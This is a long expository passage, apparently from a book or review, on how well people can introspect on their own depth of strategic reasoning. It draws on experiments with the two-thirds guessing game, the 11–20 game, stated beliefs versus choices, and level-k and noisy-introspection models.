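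The experiment doesn't establish that people invent their explanations even when nobody has tricked them, though Johansson and colleagues raise this as a radical possibility. A participant holding a photograph has good reason to believe that she chose it. She may therefore sincerely describe what she likes about the face in front of her, having forgotten which one she picked. If nobody had switched the photographs, the features she describes might well have been among her original reasons.

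Players in a guessing game may also be harder to fool than people choosing a face, who can decide in two seconds without working through any steps. A player who reached 22 by multiplying twice has intermediate numbers to remember, so she might notice the trick if an experimenter told her she had named 45. A player who picked 22 by instinct would have much less to check the claim against.

### When people can report their thinking

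In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued that researchers had been asking people the wrong questions. They proposed that people can report whatever they are currently attending to because it is in short-term memory, which holds a few items briefly. Some of this passes into long-term memory, and people can retrieve it later with effort and some mistakes. People cannot report what they never attended to, so they have to guess if asked about it.

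Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in her head can report that she reached 315 on the way, because she had to keep that number in mind. But she can't say how she knows that 3 plus 4 is 7, since the answer comes to her without any noticeable steps. As people get used to a task, they also stop attending to its intermediate steps and can no longer report them.

On this view, most of the people in Nisbett and Wilson's studies had nothing to remember, because the questions required a comparison between what they did and what they would have done otherwise, which was never part of their thinking. A shopper judging stockings attends to the stockings, and only a researcher who compares many shoppers can see the effect of the stockings' position. Similarly, a student can't remember that she would have named another detergent if she had learned a different list.

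Ericsson and Simon also argue that the questions often came too late. This objection is less convincing, because the interviewers asked about the stockings as soon as people announced a choice. Nisbett and Wilson say that in most of the research they review, participants explained themselves immediately afterwards, often within seconds. They agree that explanations get worse after a longer delay, and expect them to become more stereotyped as people forget the details.

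People's reports fit their behaviour much better when they describe what they have just been attending to. Ericsson and Simon cite an analysis by Dulany and O'Connell of an experiment in which people stated a rule each time they sorted a card. They put the card where their rule required on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. But people who have just announced a rule have an obvious reason to follow it, so the result is weaker evidence about whether they can describe a choice they made without announcing anything.

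The wording of the question also matters. If an experimenter asks a player, "Did you consider that the others would also do the calculation?", a yes is weak evidence because the question already contains the answer. Asking what she considered is better, and an account that mentions the others' calculation without any prompting is better still. Ericsson and Simon also recommend asking about one particular decision soon after it happens, since "How did you play these games?" encourages the player to give a general theory.

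They distinguish thinking aloud from explaining. Saying her thoughts as they come may slow a person down a little but shouldn't change what she thinks. Explaining them makes her look for connections she might otherwise have ignored. By this standard, the message to a teammate comes at a good time but is the wrong kind of report, since the player has to justify her number to someone else. A recording of her muttering while she decides would be less tidy but probably closer to her reasoning.

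Even a good report of this kind is more reliable about what it includes than about what it leaves out. People tend to stop talking when a problem becomes difficult, so their reports may omit much of their deepest reasoning. A player who mentions one step probably took it, but she may also have taken a second without mentioning it, which supports the coders' cautious lower bound.

The two sides agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to and can often describe the intermediate results of their thinking. In the two-thirds game, a player who goes from 50 to 33 to 22 is well placed to report the intermediate results, 50 and 33, if someone asks soon enough. Explaining why she started at 50 is harder, because the number may just have come to mind. If a third step never occurred to her, she has no memory of deciding against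 it, so any reason she gives for stopping at 22 is likely to be a guess.

### Reports that are better than an observer's guess

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tested how well people knew their own decision process when they had several things to weigh, such as the features of a home to rent. Across five studies, participants made a series of choices and then reported how they thought they had made them. The researchers fitted mathematical models to each person's choices to identify the process behind them, allowing for differences in strategy between people, and compared the result with the person's report.

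The participants' reports were more accurate than the guesses of informed observers, the standard Nisbett and Wilson had proposed. Morris and colleagues conclude that people often know how they made such choices. This is probably the best evidence here that retrospective reports can draw on information an outsider lacks. It still doesn't prove that participants observed the process itself, since they may have remembered their choices and noticed a pattern in them.

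Farber (2026) reports a much less encouraging result in a student thesis. He had 471 people each make 27 choices between foods that differed in nine attributes, and also rank those attributes by importance. Only 12.9% ranked first the attribute that seemed to matter most in their choices, compared with about 11% expected from random guessing. But 27 choices are few to estimate how someone weighs nine attributes, so some of the mismatches may be errors in the estimates. People may also have ranked what they think should matter to them in general, rather than what mattered in these choices.

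Weighing attributes also differs from reasoning in steps. A renter who says that price mattered more to her than size may have noticed that preference in many earlier decisions. A player in her first guessing game has no such history to draw on when asked how far she reasoned.

### Asking players to count their steps

No published experiment appears to have asked players directly how many steps of reasoning they took and compared their answers with their play. The closest evidence comes from written explanations, such as the comments Nagel collected after each round and the messages to teammates. In the replication, coders counted the steps rather than the players.

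An experimenter could ask some players how many steps of reasoning they took immediately after they choose, and ask others an hour later. Observers who saw only the choices would also estimate the number of steps, and the players' reports would have to be more accurate than those estimates. The experimenter would need to explain what counts as a step without teaching the players to take more of them. Otherwise, a player who assumed that the average would be 50 and chose 33 could reasonably report one step or two, depending on whether she counted the assumption.

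## Stopping because one cannot go on, or because others are expected to stop

A player who names 22 in the two-thirds game may explain that the others won't reason past 33. She could say this even if 22 was as far as she could reason, because a player who can reason only two steps can't imagine an opponent who reasons more than one step.

More questions might deepen her reasoning, so researchers instead change the situation and see whether her choice changes. If she had reached her limit, teaching her the rest of the chain should lower her number. If she stopped because of what she expected from the others, the lesson should not change her number, but more sophisticated opponents should.

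### The cost of another step

Alaoui and Penta (2014), in *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*, built a model in which a player can stop reasoning either because they cannot go further or because they expect the other player to stop. They illustrate it with a version of the 11–20 game. Two players each name a whole number from 11 to 20 and receive that many tokens. A player who names one less than the other gets a bonus of at least 20 tokens. If both name the same number, each gets 10 extra. Someone who ignores the other player names 20. One step of reasoning leads to 19, two lead to 18, and so on until the chain ends at 11.

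In the model, the $k$-th step of reasoning has a cost $c(k)$, which reflects how hard the player finds it, and a value $v(k)$, which depends on the payoffs. The player goes on until the next step would cost more than it is worth, so her limit is

$$\hat{k} = \min\{k : c(k) \le v(k) \text{ and } c(k+1) > v(k+1)\}.$$

A larger bonus can make further steps worthwhile and so raise the limit. So $\hat{k}$ is how far she gets at the current stakes, and she may be capable of reasoning further. Alaoui and Penta say only that people behave as if they did this calculation, so there is no reason to expect a player to be able to report how much effort her next step would have taken.

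Her choice also depends on her opponent. Let $d$ be the number of steps she would expect him to take if she could follow his reasoning all the way. She wants to go one step further than $d$ but can't go past her own limit, $\hat{k}$, so her played depth is the smaller of $\hat{k}$ and $d+1$.

*Reasoning about Others' Reasoning* (Alaoui and Penta, 2017) gives an example of a player who changes her choice first because she can reason further, and then because she expects her opponent to. When the bonus is 20 tokens, her limit is three steps and her opponent takes four, which is more than she can follow. She names 17. If the bonus rises to 80 for her alone, her limit might rise to six, enough to see that he will take four steps, so she takes five and names 15. If his bonus then rises too, she expects him to go at least as far as she can, and she names 14.

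A player who stops because she expects her opponent to stop may have followed the chain to 11 and then gone back to an earlier step, or she may have stopped thinking as soon as she was one step ahead of him. Alaoui and Penta point out that both versions of the model predict the same choices. Only the player's own account could show which happened, as a few of the messages to teammates did.

### Teaching players the rest of the chain

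Alaoui and Penta tested the model on 120 students at the Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona. They labelled half the students by subject, as "humanities" or "math and sciences", and the other half by their score on a short test of strategic reasoning, as "high" or "low". The students knew their own label and their opponent's. They took more steps when the bonus rose from 20 to 80 tokens, and more steps against science students and high scorers than against the others. Their expectations about the opponent therefore affected how many steps they took, but the results don't show whether any of them had also reached the limit of their own reasoning.

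To find out, the researchers gave 80 of the students a tutorial that explained the chain of best responses down to 11, the number that perfectly rational players would name, without telling them what people usually choose. The students then played again, sometimes against opponents who had not had the tutorial. Against these opponents, a student who had named 18 because she expected them to name 19 had no reason to change her choice, but one who had named 18 because she couldn't reason any further might now go lower.

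| Players | Opponent without the tutorial | Average fall in the number named |
|---|---|---|
| Science students and high scorers | Same group | 0.71 |
| Science students and high scorers | Humanities students or low scorers | 0.32 |
| Humanities students and low scorers | Same group | 0.85 |
| Humanities students and low scorers | Science students or high scorers | 1.92 |

A fall of 1 in the number named means one more step of reasoning. The largest change came from students who faced opponents they considered stronger. This fits the model, because these students had the most reason to go further than they could. The smallest change came from students who faced opponents they considered weaker, and Alaoui and Penta call it insignificant in one place and significant in another. When both players had taken the tutorial, only about half of the students named 11, perhaps because they doubted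 that their opponents had understood it.

A second experiment used 60 other students and no labels, and this time the tutorial made no significant difference. Alaoui and Penta conclude that people who know nothing in particular about their opponents tend to assume that they themselves are more sophisticated, so their own limit doesn't affect their choice. This evidence suggests that "the others won't think further" is often a player's real reason for stopping when her opponents are people in general, but is less often the whole reason when she thinks they are good at this sort of game.

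The second experiment also helps with the objection that students named lower numbers after the tutorial because the experimenters seemed to recommend them. If that were the reason, the unlabelled students should have done the same. But the two experiments also differed in what students could assume about their opponent. The unlabelled students played against a number chosen before any tutorial, by someone playing against another untaught player. In the first experiment, the instructions seem to have ruled out a tutorial only for the opponent. A student might have wondered whether her opponent knew she had been taught and had reasoned more deeply because of it, which would lower her number even if she had never been at the limit of her own reasoning.

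The researchers also raised the stakes for the unlabelled students in two stages. When only their own bonus rose, students went slightly deeper on average, though the effect was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.054). When their opponents' bonus rose as well, they went another 0.55 steps deeper, which was significant. Students evidently considered how hard their opponents would think. The effect of their own bonus is more puzzling, because in the model it can matter only to players at their limit, and the tutorial had produced little evidence of such players in this group.

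### How many players are at their limit

Alaoui and Penta write that the limit was binding "for a large fraction of subjects" in some conditions, but they report average changes, not the number of such subjects. An average fall of 0.71 could mean that 71% of subjects went one step further or that 10% went seven steps further. Alaoui, Janezic and Penta (2020) later published the tutorial method in a journal.

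Chen, Fong and Lin (2024), in *Measuring Higher-Order Rationality with Belief Control*, describe an experiment by Bosch-Rosa and Meissner that removed the opponent. Each participant chose both numbers in a two-player version of the guessing game and received both players' payoffs. The best pair was 0 and 0, and 69% of participants didn't choose it. They can't have stopped because they expected someone else to stop, though some may have misunderstood the game. Chen and colleagues also cite a study by Jin, which found that ability limited around half of the players who stopped at the second or third level of reasoning.

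Friedenberg and Kneeland (2023), in *Is Bounded Reasoning about Rationality Driven by Limited Ability?*, reached a seemingly different conclusion, that at least 60% of their participants stopped short for reasons other than limited ability. Their method is easiest to follow with two players, Ann and Bob, who play two games. Bob's payoffs are the same in both games. Ann's are too, except that the researchers have shuffled the labels on her choices, so she earns from choice *d* in one game what she earned from choice *a* in the other.

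If Bob thinks that Ann picks without looking at her payoffs, he has no reason to play the two games differently. If he thinks that she follows any method, even choosing whatever could pay her lucky number, he should expect her choice to change when the labels do, and his own best response may change too. If he does change his choice, but not to the one that would be best against a rational Ann, he must have been thinking about how she decides without being sure that she would decide well. An economist who counted only his steps of reasoning about rational opponents would underestimate his depth.

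Participants with this gap also earned more on average than the others, so not relying on other people's rationality may have been sensible. The result is still compatible with the evidence of limits. Most participants could reason at least one stage further than their reliance on others' rationality suggested, but they may have been unable to follow a longer chain to the end.

### Opponents who seem rational but unpredictable

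Level-k players always believe they think further ahead than their opponents, but a real player might suspect that an opponent can think further than she can, without knowing what he would conclude. *Magic Mirror on the Wall, Who Is the Smartest One of All?* (Halevy, Hoelzemann and Kneeland, 2022) introduces two games designed to identify such players.

In the simpler game, the opponent has one choice that pays him the most whatever the player does. If she trusts him to be rational, she knows what he will choose, and her best response earns her $12 for certain. He has no such choice in the harder game. The table shows her payoffs in the harder game, in Canadian dollars.

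| Her choice | He picks A | He picks B | He picks C | He picks D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 12 | 13 | 11 |
| b | 4 | 14 | 0 | 6 |
| c | 10 | 0 | 11 | 12 |
| d | 13 | 8 | 6 | 0 |

An opponent who looks only at his own payoffs picks C, which has the highest average for him. Her best response is *a*, which earns her $13. An opponent who foresees this picks B, and her best response to B is *b*, which earns her $14. An opponent who foresees her choosing *b* goes back to C. However many steps she reasons through, she expects B or C. She can get $12 or $13 by choosing *a*, or $14 by choosing *b* if she is sure of B. The harder game should therefore be worth more than $12 to anyone who reasons in steps.

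A player who believes only that her opponent is rational can't rule out any of his four choices, because each is sensible given some belief about what she will do. If she considers all four equally likely, her best choice is *a*, which earns her $9 on average, so she should prefer the simpler game.

Halevy and colleagues had 235 participants play both games against an undergraduate and against a PhD student in economics. The participants then decided, for each game, whether to be paid according to the choice they had made or to take a fixed sum, which ranged from $8 to $14. The sum at which they switched showed how much they valued the game.

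The researchers focused on 343 cases in which the participant had made the $12 choice in the simpler game, which suggests that she had thought about her opponent's incentives. In 189 of them (55%), she valued the simpler game at least as much as the harder one. The share was higher, at 125 of 197 (63%), among cases in which she also valued the simpler game at about $12, as she would if she were sure that her opponent was rational. Results from two control games suggested that a general liking for small or simple games didn't explain the preference.

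These players act as if they know they can't reason any further. They accept less money to avoid a game where they would have to predict someone whose thinking they can't follow. This self-knowledge is limited, since a player can notice that she has no good prediction without knowing how many steps of reasoning she took or what the next one would be.

Some results make this interpretation less certain. If players were recognising that an opponent was beyond them, they should have done so more often with the PhD student. But of the 144 participants whom the researchers could compare, 103 ranked the two games the same way against both opponents. Another 18 switched to favouring the simpler game when they faced the PhD student, and 23 did the opposite. Many participants may find other people hard to predict, however clever those people are.

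A participant might also trust her opponent to spot an obvious best choice in the simpler game but expect him to make mistakes in the harder one. Suppose she thinks he will pick C unless he gets confused, in which case he will pick at random. If the chance of confusion is above one in four, choosing *a* earns her less than $12 on average. She would then prefer the simpler game because of his limits rather than her own.

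Participants could also write notes about their reasoning, which the researchers compared with the values. Among participants who seemed sure that their opponent was rational, those who wrote that his choice in the harder game was predictable valued that game more highly in 22 of 52 cases, compared with 14 of 53 for those whose notes didn't mention this. The notes were therefore somewhat related to behaviour, but participants who wrote that they could predict their opponent usually didn't value the game as if they could.

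### The same player in another game

A player who says "I usually think two steps ahead" makes a claim about more than one game. Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015), in *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication*, tested whether such a claim could be true. They had 116 Ohio State University students play four "undercutting" games, in which a player usually wins by naming a number one lower than her opponent's, and six two-player guessing games like those in the Stanford experiment. They assigned each student a level in each game.

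| Games compared | Students at the same level in both | Expected if levels were random |
|---|---|---|
| Two undercutting games | 57.6% | 26.3% |
| Two guessing games | 34.7% | 31.1% |
| All undercutting games with all guessing games | 27.3% | 29.4% |

Knowing a student's level in one undercutting game was a real help in predicting her level in another, but almost no help in predicting her level in the guessing games. When one student reasoned further than another in the undercutting games, the order was reversed in the guessing games about as often as it stayed the same.

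Some of this instability may come from the measurements. Only 14% of the guesses in the guessing games exactly matched what a player at one of the levels would guess, so the researchers assigned most levels by the closest fit. The figure was 49% in an earlier experiment with similar games, which had longer instructions and a test on best responses. Georganas and colleagues suspect that many of their students weren't reasoning in steps in the guessing games. When they changed the payoffs so that one guess was best whatever the opponent did, very few students chose it.

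If that is right, many of these players had no depth to report in the guessing games, even if they had a clear depth in the undercutting games. A player might correctly describe her reasoning in one undercutting game, or even best-respond to her own earlier guesses as some of the Stanford players did, and still be wrong to conclude that she is a two-step thinker.

### Opponents who never stop reasoning

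A player's level could also vary between games because her expectations of other people vary, while her capacity stays the same. Chen and colleagues tested this by replacing human opponents with computers and telling participants that the computers were fully rational. A participant who stopped early could no longer justify it by claiming that her opponent wouldn't think further. For comparison, participants also played against choices that other people had made.

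The experiment used guessing games and four-player "ring" games. In a ring game, each player's payoff depends on her own choice and that of the next player round the ring, except that the last player has one choice that is always best. The third player has to work out what the last will do, the second what the third will do, and the first what the second will do. The researchers measured a participant's depth by counting how many rounds of ruling out bad choices her choice would survive. This measure doesn't require assuming a level-0 belief.

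Participants reasoned further against the computers than against human choices, so many of them had been reasoning less deeply with people than they could. Their levels were also more consistent against the computers, where about 38% had the same level in both kinds of game, 6 percentage points more than chance would produce. Against human choices, the share with the same level in both was no different from chance.

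Chen and colleagues conclude that strategic reasoning ability may be a persistent trait, and that earlier studies missed it because they didn't control what players believed about their opponents. The comparison supports them, but 6 points is a small margin, and about 62% of participants still changed level between the two kinds of game. Telling people that their opponent is fully rational may also prompt them to take steps they wouldn't otherwise have thought of. A player may well have a capacity that carries over between games, but she would have had little chance to learn what it is from playing against other people, because she often had no reason to use all of it against them.

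## People who state what they expect and then choose otherwise

Researchers can ask a player how likely she thinks each of an opponent's choices is, instead of changing her opponents. They can then calculate her best response from her answer. If she chooses something else, her choice didn't follow from her stated expectation in the way that level-k and most other models assume.

### Beliefs that imply more steps than choices

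*Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games* (Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker, 2008) reports an experiment in which people played 14 two-player games and also stated how likely they thought each of their opponent's actions was. Each player had three actions, and a table showed what both players would earn from each combination. On average, people failed to choose the best response to their own stated beliefs in almost half of the games, compared with two-thirds for someone choosing at random.

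Wolff and Folli (2024) report in *Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?* that players in that experiment chose the best response to their stated beliefs 52% of the time, or 59% when they stated those beliefs before choosing. The other experiments they list have rates between 56% and 89%. The highest rate comes from a game with two actions, where a random choice is right half the time.

Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker also found that people's stated beliefs implied deeper strategic thinking than their choices did. In a 2004 version of the paper, they add that people seemed to pay more attention to their opponent's incentives when stating beliefs than when playing.

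### One game worked through

An invented game of the same size shows how a person's belief can imply one more step of reasoning than their choice does. In each cell, the first number is her earnings in pounds and the second is his.

| Her choice | He picks Left | He picks Centre | He picks Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 10, 6 | 8, 8 | 2, 4 |
| Middle | 4, 0 | 6, 2 | 4, 10 |
| Bottom | 2, 0 | 4, 0 | 8, 2 |

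She says there is a 60% chance that he will pick Right, and a 20% chance each of Left and Centre. Her expected earnings are then

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Top:}\quad & 0.2 \cdot 10 + 0.2 \cdot 8 + 0.6 \cdot 2 = 4.8 \\
\text{Middle:}\quad & 0.2 \cdot 4 + 0.2 \cdot 6 + 0.6 \cdot 4 = 4.4 \\
\text{Bottom:}\quad & 0.2 \cdot 2 + 0.2 \cdot 4 + 0.6 \cdot 8 = 6.0
\end{aligned}
$$

so she should choose Bottom. Instead she chooses Top.

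Top has the highest average payoff for her, so a level-1 player, who assumes the opponent picks at random, would choose it. Right has the highest average payoff for him, so by expecting Right she treats him as a level-1 player. The best response to Right is Bottom, the level-2 choice. By choosing Top, she played at a depth of one step, although her stated belief would support two.

A small change in her belief would also change her best choice. If she divides the remaining probability equally between Left and Centre, Bottom is best only when she thinks Right is more than 50% likely. If she thought Right was 40% likely, Top would earn her £6.20 on average and Bottom £5.

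### Choosing with the belief on the screen

A player might choose badly because she hasn't thought about her opponent or has forgotten what she expected. Alempaki, Colman and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the failure to best respond in experimental games*, tried to remove both problems. They gave 100 students at the University of Nottingham eight games of this size. In each game, a student first ranked the possible pairs of payoffs from most to least preferred, then estimated how many of the ten players in the other role would take each action. She then chose her own action with her ranking and estimates still on the screen.

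Students chose the best response to their stated beliefs 54% of the time, with rates from 42% to 68% across the games. Assuming that students disliked risk didn't change the average. Getting students to think through the games first made no clear difference to how they played, since another 94 students who played without ranking or estimating anything beforehand made choices of about the same sophistication.

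The students' beliefs again seem to be one step ahead of their choices. On average, they thought there was a 52% chance that their opponent would take his level-1 action. If they had acted on that belief, many should have taken their own level-2 action, but they did so only 41% of the time and took their level-1 action 50% of the time. These averages are a rough guide, since in five of the eight games the level-1 and level-2 actions are the same for one of the two players. The number of steps in a belief is also hard to determine. *S Equilibrium*, a 2023 paper on thirteen games, counted only 3.7% of stated beliefs as matching level-k predictions.

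### Expectations formed because someone asked

The player in the worked example might have chosen Top because its payoffs looked good, without considering what her opponent would do. When the experimenter asks what she expects, she looks at his payoffs for the first time and sees that Right is attractive to him. Her answer is honest, but she formed the belief after she chose. This would explain why Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker found deeper thinking in the stated beliefs than in the choices. If this is what usually happens, a stated expectation is better evidence of how deeply a player can reason when asked than of the reasoning behind her choice.

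Wolff and Folli tested how settled such beliefs are by asking for them twice. In each of six rounds, 58 people chose one of four boxes and won money if a randomly selected participant in an earlier experiment had chosen a different one. The best choice was the box they thought the other person was least likely to have picked. They stated the probability that the other person had picked each box, waited seven seconds, and stated the probabilities again without learning anything new. Of the 58 people, 30 changed their minds about the least likely box in at least half of the rounds.

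In the second question, the researchers said they were interested in whether estimates change over time, which may have encouraged some people to change theirs. But people whose choice fit their first answer were about 20 percentage points less likely to change it, and a wish to please the researchers wouldn't obviously explain that difference.

Wolff and Folli explain the changes with a model in which people have a range of plausible estimates instead of a single one. Whenever a player needs an estimate, she draws one at random from this range and treats it as correct. She makes one draw to choose and another to answer the question. If a share $\varepsilon$ of her draws favour the wrong action in a game with two actions, her choice will match her stated belief with probability

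$$\varepsilon^2 + (1-\varepsilon)^2.$$

Suppose the player in the worked example usually thinks Right is more than 50% likely, but 30% of her draws fall below that, where Top is the better choice. She will then appear consistent only 58% of the time, although she always responds correctly to the estimate she has just drawn. (Middle is never her best choice as long as she considers Left and Centre equally likely, so the formula applies.)

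Their main experiment, in which people saw up to 360 earlier choices before deciding, supports this account. Seeing more choices didn't make people more consistent overall. It made them more consistent when those choices pointed to the same box as the belief they later stated, and less consistent when the choices pointed to a different one. Information that conflicts with what someone already thinks can leave them less certain, so their draws will vary more.

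On this account, a stated expectation is one draw, and the choice may rest on another. But the model doesn't explain why the beliefs should be deeper than the choices, since draws from the same range would be equally deep on average. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker also tested and rejected random noise as an explanation for the mismatch in their data. So people probably think about their opponent differently when someone asks about him.

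That can't be the whole explanation either, because the students in Alempaki and colleagues' study had already stated their beliefs when they chose. Asking people for their beliefs first may change how some of them play. Rutstrom and Wilcox (*Stated beliefs versus inferred beliefs*) found this effect in a repeated game, but only in the early rounds and only for players whose payoffs were very uneven. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker found mostly insignificant effects.

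### How the wording changes the answer

If people form beliefs partly in response to a question, its wording should affect their answers. In *Biases in Beliefs*, Bauer and Wolff (2018) used a game in which two players pick from the same set of boxes and do better if they pick different ones. After choosing, some participants stated the probability that their opponent had picked each box. Others answered the same question about a person they weren't playing against, or estimated what percentage of all other participants had picked each box. Opponents were matched at random, so all three questions should get the same answer.

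The beliefs people stated depended on whom they were asked about. People who answered about others in general, or about someone they weren't playing, tended to expect choices like their own. This made their own choices look poor, since the aim was to choose differently from the opponent. People who answered about their opponent stated beliefs that fitted their choices better. Depending on the wording, between 50% and 72% of choices were best responses to the stated belief. When participants answered about their opponent before choosing, the figure was 57%, which Bauer and Wolff consider a plausible estimate of the true rate.

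In *Biases in Belief Reports*, the published version of this work, Folli and Wolff argue that people start by assuming that others are like them, whichever question they are asked. Someone who picked box 2 then expects her opponent to have picked it too. That would mean she chose badly, so she adjusts her answer to fit what she did. In another game, where expecting the opponent to be similar didn't make a player's own choice look bad, players assumed as much similarity when asked about the opponent as when asked about everyone. Folli and Wolff can't observe these processes directly, but the answers fit their account.

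A close match between belief and choice can therefore make people's self-knowledge look better than it is. Some of the 72% probably comes from accurate but ungrounded reports, in which people invent an expectation to justify a choice, much as others explain why they preferred a face they had rejected.

The wording may affect how people play as well as what they report. Bauer and Wolff found that people played the same game differently depending on whether the instructions described one opponent or a whole population. Zihlmann (2026), in *Compressed Beliefs*, found that reported beliefs depend on a default suggested by the question's design, even when that default carries no information. This held in the laboratory, in sports betting and in official surveys of expected inflation.

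### Expectations that players hold but don't use

Someone may also have a belief before she chooses and not use it. This explanation fits the students in Alempaki and colleagues' study best, since their estimates were in front of them. To use her estimates, a student would have to multiply each of nine payoffs by a probability and add up three totals. In a matrix game, it is easier to choose the action with the highest average payoff, or the one that could earn £10. Players in the Stanford guessing games almost always chose the best response when they could see their opponent's number, but they had only one number to multiply.

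The student could then accurately report what she expects and still make a different choice from the one her report predicts. A researcher who used the report to estimate her depth would credit her with a step of reasoning that she took when thinking about her opponent but not when deciding what to do. Language models may also predict an opponent correctly and then choose as if they hadn't.

The students probably didn't ignore their beliefs altogether, because they were less likely to depart from the best response when doing so would have cost them more. Students who departed from it gave up an average of £2 in expected earnings. The pattern is only weak evidence that they used their beliefs, though. An action that is much better given a player's belief will often have a higher average payoff too, so she could choose it without thinking about her opponent.

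### Other aims and ordinary mistakes

Calling a choice a failure to best-respond also assumes that the player only wants to earn as much as possible. Alempaki and colleagues could check this because the rankings showed how much each student cared about the other player's earnings. When they used each student's own rankings to work out her best response, the rate of best responses rose from 54% to 57%. It rose from 54% to 61% among the 44 students who disliked unequal payoffs, and didn't change among the 55 who seemed to care only about their own earnings.

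The worked example shows why a dislike of inequality explains so little. The expected gap between the two players' earnings is £2 if she chooses Top and £4.80 if she chooses Bottom, but Bottom earns her £1.20 more. To prefer Top, she would have to mind each pound of inequality at least 43% as much as losing a pound herself. Based on their rankings, the students minded a pound of inequality about a sixth as much as losing a pound themselves.

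The rankings may miss other motives, such as wanting to repay an opponent who seems kind. Rey Biel (2004), in *Equilibrium Play and Best Response to (Stated) Beliefs in Constant Sum Games*, found that 73% of choices were best responses in games where the two players' earnings always add up to the same total, so nobody can give up money to make the pair better off. But Rey Biel's later figures, listed by Wolff and Folli, are 69% for such games and 65% for games where the total varies, so this motive probably accounts for only a small part of the gap.

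If other aims explain a choice, the stated expectation may be completely sound. A player may expect her opponent to choose Right, know that Bottom would earn her more, and choose Top because she prefers the outcomes it could lead to. The mistake would be the researcher's assumption about what she wants.

People also make ordinary mistakes, and small mistakes are more common than large ones. In the games covered by *S Equilibrium* (2023), 63.8% of choices were best responses to the stated belief, 25.6% were second best and 10.6% were the worst of the three options. Someone who is unsure about her opponent or careless with the arithmetic will mostly confuse options that are close in value.

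Mistakes like these should partly cancel out over many games, so a player's beliefs and choices may agree better overall than in any one game. Gill and Rosokha (2026), in *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, cite an experiment in which Danz and colleagues estimated each person's level once from beliefs alone and once from choices alone, and found that the two estimates largely agreed. According to Wolff and Folli's list, only 63% of choices in that experiment were best responses.

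Stated beliefs can also distinguish people who make the same choice for different reasons. Gill and Rosokha asked 394 students to choose a strategy for a repeated game in which two players can cooperate or betray each other. One student might always betray because she thinks the others choose their strategies at random, which is level-1 reasoning. Another might always betray because she expects the others to betray her, which is what a level-2 player would expect in that game. Gill and Rosokha count a student as level-1 or level-2 only if both her strategy and her stated belief are close enough to those predicted for that level.

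## Why a step that was never reasoned through feels obvious

A chain of strategic reasoning has to start from an assumption, such as that careless people will average 50 in the two-thirds game. This level-0 belief can seem too obvious to need checking. Economists make a similar assumption when they decide what a non-strategic player would do and count everyone else's steps from there. In one version of the 11–20 game, the economists and many of the players seem to have got that assumption wrong.

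### A game with an obvious starting point

In the standard 11–20 game, a player earns a bonus by naming one less than her opponent. Goeree, Louis and Zhang (2016), in *Noisy Introspection in the "11–20" Game*, kept the numbers but put them in a row of ten boxes. A player receives the number in the box she picks, plus 20 points if her box is immediately to the left of her opponent's. In their Extreme version, the boxes contain, from left to right, 19, 18, 17, 16, 15, 14, 13, 12, 11 and 20.

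Goeree and colleagues call 20 the "obvious" choice for someone who doesn't think about the opponent, since more points are better than fewer. If that is right, a level-1 player picks the box to the left of 20, which contains 11, and earns 31. A level-2 player picks 12, a level-3 player picks 13, and it takes nine steps to reach 19. But most people who play this version pick 19 or 20. Few people reason more than three steps in other games, so it is hard to believe that so many reason nine steps here.

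Wang and colleagues looked for the answer in the messages that their 72 students wrote to teammates. In this game, the messages of 31 students showed no reasoning about the opponent. Only 12 of these non-strategic students (39%) suggested 20, while eight suggested 19 and 11 suggested numbers from 18 down to 12. The strategic students had expected 20 to be more common. In the 21 messages that stated a level-0 belief, they put an average of 70% of the weight on 20.

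The difference matters because a player who picks 11 gives up 9 points for a chance of winning 20. If a share $p$ of her opponents pick 20, she does better with 11 than with 20 only when

$$11 + 20p > 20, \quad \text{or} \quad p > 0.45.$$

The table shows what three of the boxes earn on average against different opponents.

| Her box | Everyone picks 20 | Opponents match the average stated belief | Opponents match the 31 non-strategic students |
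|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 31 | 25 | 18.7 |
| 19 | 19 | 21.1 | more than 20 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

A player who acted on the average belief would pick 11 and expect 25 points. Against the 31 non-strategic students she would earn less than 19 points, although she could have had 20 for certain.

Wang and colleagues calculate that the best response to the 31 students' choices is 19. The best response to 19 is 20, because no box stands to the left of 19. So 19 is one step of reasoning and 20 is two if researchers start from what these students did, but 19 is nine steps if they assume instead that non-strategic players pick 20.

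A wrong starting point may also make a player's depth look less stable than it is. The students' choices in this game were unrelated to their choices in the two-thirds game (correlation −0.02). The depths that coders read from their messages were weakly correlated across the two games, at 0.26 for the lower bounds and 0.27 for the upper bounds, although neither correlation was quite statistically significant.

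The evidence that the players were wrong is weaker than the evidence that the economists were. Coders recorded a student's level-0 belief using only the numbers she mentioned. If she wrote that people would take the 20, the coders recorded her as expecting every non-strategic player to take it, even if she meant only most of them. This could explain part of the gap between 70% and 39%. With so few messages, the difference between beliefs and choices was also only just significant.

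Some of the 31 students may have thought about the game. The coders looked for reasoning about the opponent, and a student could decide that 20 guaranteed points were better than a gamble without any such reasoning. Of the 47 students who suggested 19 or 20, 34 mentioned securing a safe payoff.

### Players who expect others to make mistakes

Goeree and colleagues suggest instead that 19 is popular because players make mistakes and expect their opponents to make them too. Goeree and Charles Holt introduced this idea, called noisy introspection, in *A Model of Noisy Introspection* (2004).

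Suppose a player thinks her opponent is equally likely to pick any box. Every box except the last then gives her a 10% chance of winning the 20-point bonus, which adds 2 points on average. Picking 19 is worth 21 points on average, compared with 20 for the last box and 13 for the box containing 11. The player can arrive at 19 in a single step because she gives up only one point for some chance of winning 20.

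The model extends this to players who take more steps. Let $P_k(a)$ be the probability that a level-$k$ player picks box $a$, and let $\pi(a, P_{k-1})$ be the average payoff of that box against level-$(k-1)$ players. Then

$$P_k(a) = \frac{\exp\left(\pi(a, P_{k-1})/\mu\right)}{\sum_b \exp\left(\pi(b, P_{k-1})/\mu\right)},$$

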